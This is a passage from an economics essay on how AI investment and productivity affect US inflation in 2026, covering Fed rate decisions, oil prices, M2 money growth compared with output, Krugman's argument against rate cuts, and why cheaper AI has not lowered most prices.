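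The Fed kept its interest rate at 3.75% to 4% in October, although two officials voted to raise it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting* (2026) and a linked report. The Fed meets again on 8 and 9 December, and markets expect a quarter-point rise then and another in January. On 10 November, Fed governor Christopher Waller said the Fed should consider a half-point rise if the CPI without food and energy had risen by at least 0.3% in October. Hours later, the Labor Department reported a 0.3% rise.

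### How much comes from the war with Iran?

Much of the movement in prices during 2026 had little to do with AI. The CPI rose 0.2% in January and 0.9% in March, fell 0.4% in June, and rose more than 0.6% in September. Data centers take years to build and companies adopt software gradually, so neither could cause such swings within months. Fuel prices can move the CPI that quickly. The war with Iran raised the price of oil, and gasoline went up 9.1% in September alone.

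But "America's inflation problem is bigger than an energy shock," Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Xinhua. PCE inflation was 1.8 percentage points above the Fed's target in October, and 1.3 points above it without food and energy, so food and energy directly account for only about half a point of the excess.

The other 1.3 points have several causes that are hard to separate. Expensive oil also raises prices outside the energy category. Airlines, for example, pay more for jet fuel, and fares rose in October. Tariffs have made imports more expensive. AI spending may be a third cause.

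### AI's two effects on prices

AI lowers prices when companies use it to do the same work for less money and competition forces them to pass on the savings. This had barely begun in spring 2026. Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* quotes David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, who doubted that most companies had yet saved much with the newest models and thought it even less likely that they had passed any savings on to customers.

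Building data centers raises prices sooner, by increasing demand for things in short supply. Axios lists three:

- **Electricity.** Household prices rose by 4.6% in the year to March, partly because of data centers.
- **Construction.** Builders' wages rose by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for all workers.
- **Memory chips.** Their prices soared, which raised costs for makers of laptops, smartphones and even cars.

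These increases are large for the people who pay them but add little to overall inflation. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the CPI, so a 4.6% rise adds about 0.12 percentage points to inflation. A 2% rise would have added 0.05 points. Even if data centers caused the whole difference, they added less than a tenth of a point.

Memory could matter more. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* that chip prices had roughly tripled. If memory is a tenth of the cost of a phone or laptop, and the maker passes on the full increase, a tripling in memory prices makes the device 20% more expensive. Households spend roughly 1% of their budgets on such devices, so the CPI would see a one-time rise of about 0.2%. Builders' wages take longer to show up in the CPI because it leaves out house prices.

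By this rough estimate, the boom in data centers has directly added two or three tenths of a percentage point to inflation. It also raises overall demand. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that purchases by American consumers and private investors, excluding inventories, grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, while output grew at 4.3%. Imports helped fill the gap.

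AI may also be holding prices down a little. If it already adds 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth, as in the path that Moneywise called realistic, the quantity equation implies that inflation is about 0.3 points lower than it would be without that growth, given the same money growth and velocity. That would roughly cancel the direct effect of the data centers, and the extra demand would leave inflation slightly higher. The net effect is too small to see in monthly figures, since gasoline alone added almost 0.3 points in September.

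Columnist Jonathan Levin is more certain, writing in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026) that AI is "clearly adding to inflation at the moment". He is probably right that AI is pushing inflation up, but the effect looks modest compared with those of oil and tariffs.

### Is output catching up with money?

Musk told Kamath in November 2025 that output would be growing faster than the money supply in about three years. One year later, the money supply is still growing faster than output.

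M2 was $23.4 trillion in September 2026, up 5.7% from a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*. Its annual growth was 4.7% in February, according to the St. Louis Fed's *M2 (M2SL)* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Money Supply Is Growing at Its Fastest Pace Since May 2022* (2026) warns investors that this growth makes a smooth return to 2% inflation less likely.

The table compares M2 with real output. The first two rows give annual rates, which show how much each would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. For instance, M2 averaged 1.6% more in the third quarter than in the second, which is a pace of 6.6% a year.

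| Period | Money (M2) | Real output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | +7.4% | +2.2% | 5.2 points |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +6.6% | +4.3% | 2.3 points |
| Year to the third quarter | +5.6% | about +2% | about 3.5 points |

The last row is the fairest test because quarterly growth is erratic. It also limits how much AI can have raised productivity, or output per hour of work. Unless Americans worked fewer hours in total, productivity across the whole economy cannot have grown much more than 2% over the year.

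If the money supply keeps growing at 5.6%, output growth would have to almost triple by the end of 2028 for Musk to be right. His guess of 4% growth for 2027 would not be enough, though the double-digit growth he once expected by mid-2027 would be.

Money growth could also slow. If higher interest rates discouraged borrowing and M2 grew by only 3% a year, 4% output growth would pass the test. Musk could then say his forecast had come true, but the Fed would deserve as much credit as AI.

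Third-quarter growth was encouraging for Musk. Another Axios report by Courtenay Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the government's upward revision to consumer spending and business investment, driven by software and the AI buildout. But growth had also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to 0.2% by the end of that year. Economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

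Money growth shows no sign of slowing to match. The St. Louis Fed's *M2 Less Small Time Deposits (M2MSL)* (2026), which covers nearly all of M2, rose at an annual rate of almost 6% between June and October. If both growth rates hold, the gap between them for the quarter will widen again to about three percentage points.

The earlier calculation for universal checks used M2 from the start of the year. With today's larger money supply, output would need to grow by about 17.4%, instead of 18%, to offset money-financed checks of $1,000 a month.

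### Would passing the test end inflation?

In 2023, US output grew by almost 3% and the money supply (M2) shrank, yet the CPI rose by 3.4% over the year. Americans were spending their pandemic savings, which raised the velocity of money, the rate at which dollars change hands. That rise mattered more for prices that year than the change in either output or the money supply, the two things Musk compares.

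Money growth of 5.7% is a little below the average since 1960, so it is not a strong warning of inflation either. The St. Louis Fed's *Does Growth in the Money Supply Predict U.S. Inflation?* (2026) finds that money growth is a poor predictor of inflation except when it moves far outside its usual range, as it did in 2020 and 2021. Checks of $1,000 a month, paid with new money, would push money growth that far again.

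The result also depends on what counts as money. Brian Romanchuk (2026), in *What's Up With Money?*, compares M2 with the monetary base, which is cash plus bank reserves. M2 has grown quickly since early 2024, mainly because private borrowers wanted credit, while the base has been shrinking most of the time since mid-2024. He points out that a writer can tell different stories by choosing which definition to use.

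M2 is a better measure of money for Musk's test than the monetary base because it includes the bank deposits that people spend. The base was 0.5% smaller in September 2026 than a year earlier, so using it would suggest that output had already outgrown money, even though inflation was still about 4%.

### The argument over lower interest rates

Musk was not alone in expecting AI to hold prices down. Early in 2026, three people in or close to the Trump administration used a similar argument to call for lower interest rates. They were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fed governor Stephen Miran and Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to lead the Fed. Krugman sums up their reasoning in three steps:

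1. AI will greatly increase productivity.
2. Higher productivity will lower the cost of production, and so lower inflation.
3. Because inflation is going to fall, the Fed can cut interest rates now.

Krugman accepts that the second step could be right, other things being equal, but rejects the conclusion. He thinks nobody yet knows whether AI will deliver large productivity gains, and he doubts that impressive technology guarantees them. Computers and the internet raised productivity growth for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and much of that boom came from mundane improvements such as Walmart's inventory management. Smartphones changed daily life after 2007, but productivity growth fell from about 2.7% a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5% in 2007–2019.

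He also argues that investment comes before the gains. Companies are already competing for chips, electricity and builders, and a rate cut would encourage still more spending before the savings arrive.

Krugman, like Halperin, expects higher interest rates if productivity does surge, because without them heavy investment would overheat the economy.

The 1990s offer some support for both sides. Alan Greenspan, then Fed chair, let unemployment fall very low without raising rates, and inflation stayed under control. That supports Warsh's view that faster productivity growth gives the Fed more freedom. But Krugman notes that Greenspan did not cut rates in response to the boom. He made only an emergency cut in 1998, when the hedge fund LTCM was failing.

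A commenter on Krugman's post objected that productivity gains would not lower prices because companies would keep them as profit. BEA reports that corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in the third, though this doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Vembu would answer that competitors eventually undercut a company with high profit margins. Both can be right if companies keep the gains at first and competition lowers prices later, but a delay of a few years would be enough to upset the timing of Musk's plan.

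Events have so far favored Krugman. When he wrote, inflation was close to 3% and the question was how far to cut rates. By late 2026, inflation was nearer 4%, and the Fed, chaired by Warsh, was debating how far to raise them. Oil explains part of that change, so the change is not a clean test of the argument about AI, but it does show the danger of cutting rates based on savings that have not yet arrived.

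### What the Fed has said since Warsh took over

Karl Schmedders (2026) recalls in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* that Warsh, before becoming Fed chair, argued that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force. The Fed's first monetary policy report under him, issued in July, discussed the money supply and highlighted rising inflation and growth led by capital investment, according to Kyle Campbell (2026) in *Money supply features in first Fed monetary policy report under Warsh*.

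By autumn Warsh was describing both effects of AI. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that at a meeting in Bangkok on 16 October he linked the surge in AI investment to pressure on prices. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) adds that he promised to contain inflation. He said AI would eventually create wealth but the path might be "very bumpy". Musk told The Economist almost the same thing.

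A month later, Warsh spoke at a Fed conference on AI in San Francisco. He said AI might speed up innovation itself and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average". He also warned of widespread job losses, and of a fall in share prices if investment in AI did not pay off. Christopher Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, noted that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centers for raising it.

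His colleagues' view and his own are compatible, because building data centers can raise prices in 2026 and the AI they run can still lower prices in 2032. But the Fed sets interest rates for the next year or two, when construction will probably have the larger effect.

### Why has cheaper AI not made most things cheaper?

AI itself is rapidly becoming cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 30 cents today would cost about 2.3 cents in a year and less than 0.2 cents in two.

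A 13-fold fall is a price cut of 92%. If AI services made up 0.5% of what the country buys, a cut that large would lower the average price of everything by just under 0.5%. Even that drop might not appear in official statistics. If a customer keeps paying $20 a month for a much better model, the recorded price stays the same unless statisticians adjust it for quality.

Customers also use more AI when prices fall. If the cost of a task falls to a thirteenth of what it was and companies run twenty times as many tasks, they spend about 50% more. Demand for chips and electricity can therefore rise even as AI gets cheaper.

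Most goods and services also need more than the work AI does well. Software should be one of the first industries to show abundance, since AI can write code and a program costs almost nothing to copy. In September 2026, MIT Sloan, a business school, described a study that found AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

The two figures could both be right if coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more. The remaining tasks limit the office's output, which is a small-scale example of the bottleneck problem from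 the discussion of scarce goods.

The 64 hours could shrink, since AI agents already test and review code and more capable ones could take over more of the rest. The 30% figure may therefore soon be out of date. Demand is a separate limit, because people have only so much time for new apps, and a program that nobody uses does little to raise living standards.

AI is further from lowering prices outside software. October's CPI excluding food and energy stayed high because prices rose for recreation, medical care, car insurance and airline fares. A car insurer can use AI to process claims with fewer staff, but its premiums depend mostly on the cost of repairing cars and treating injured people. Cutting those costs would require robots that can replace a bumper or nurse a patient, and such robots are still expensive or don't exist yet.

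For now, much of the economy's extra activity is going into building AI infrastructure. Faster investment was one of the main reasons growth picked up in the third quarter, while consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, fell slightly in October. A data center that opens in 2028 may eventually help make many things cheaper, but in 2026 its builders need electricians, chips and power that other buyers also want.
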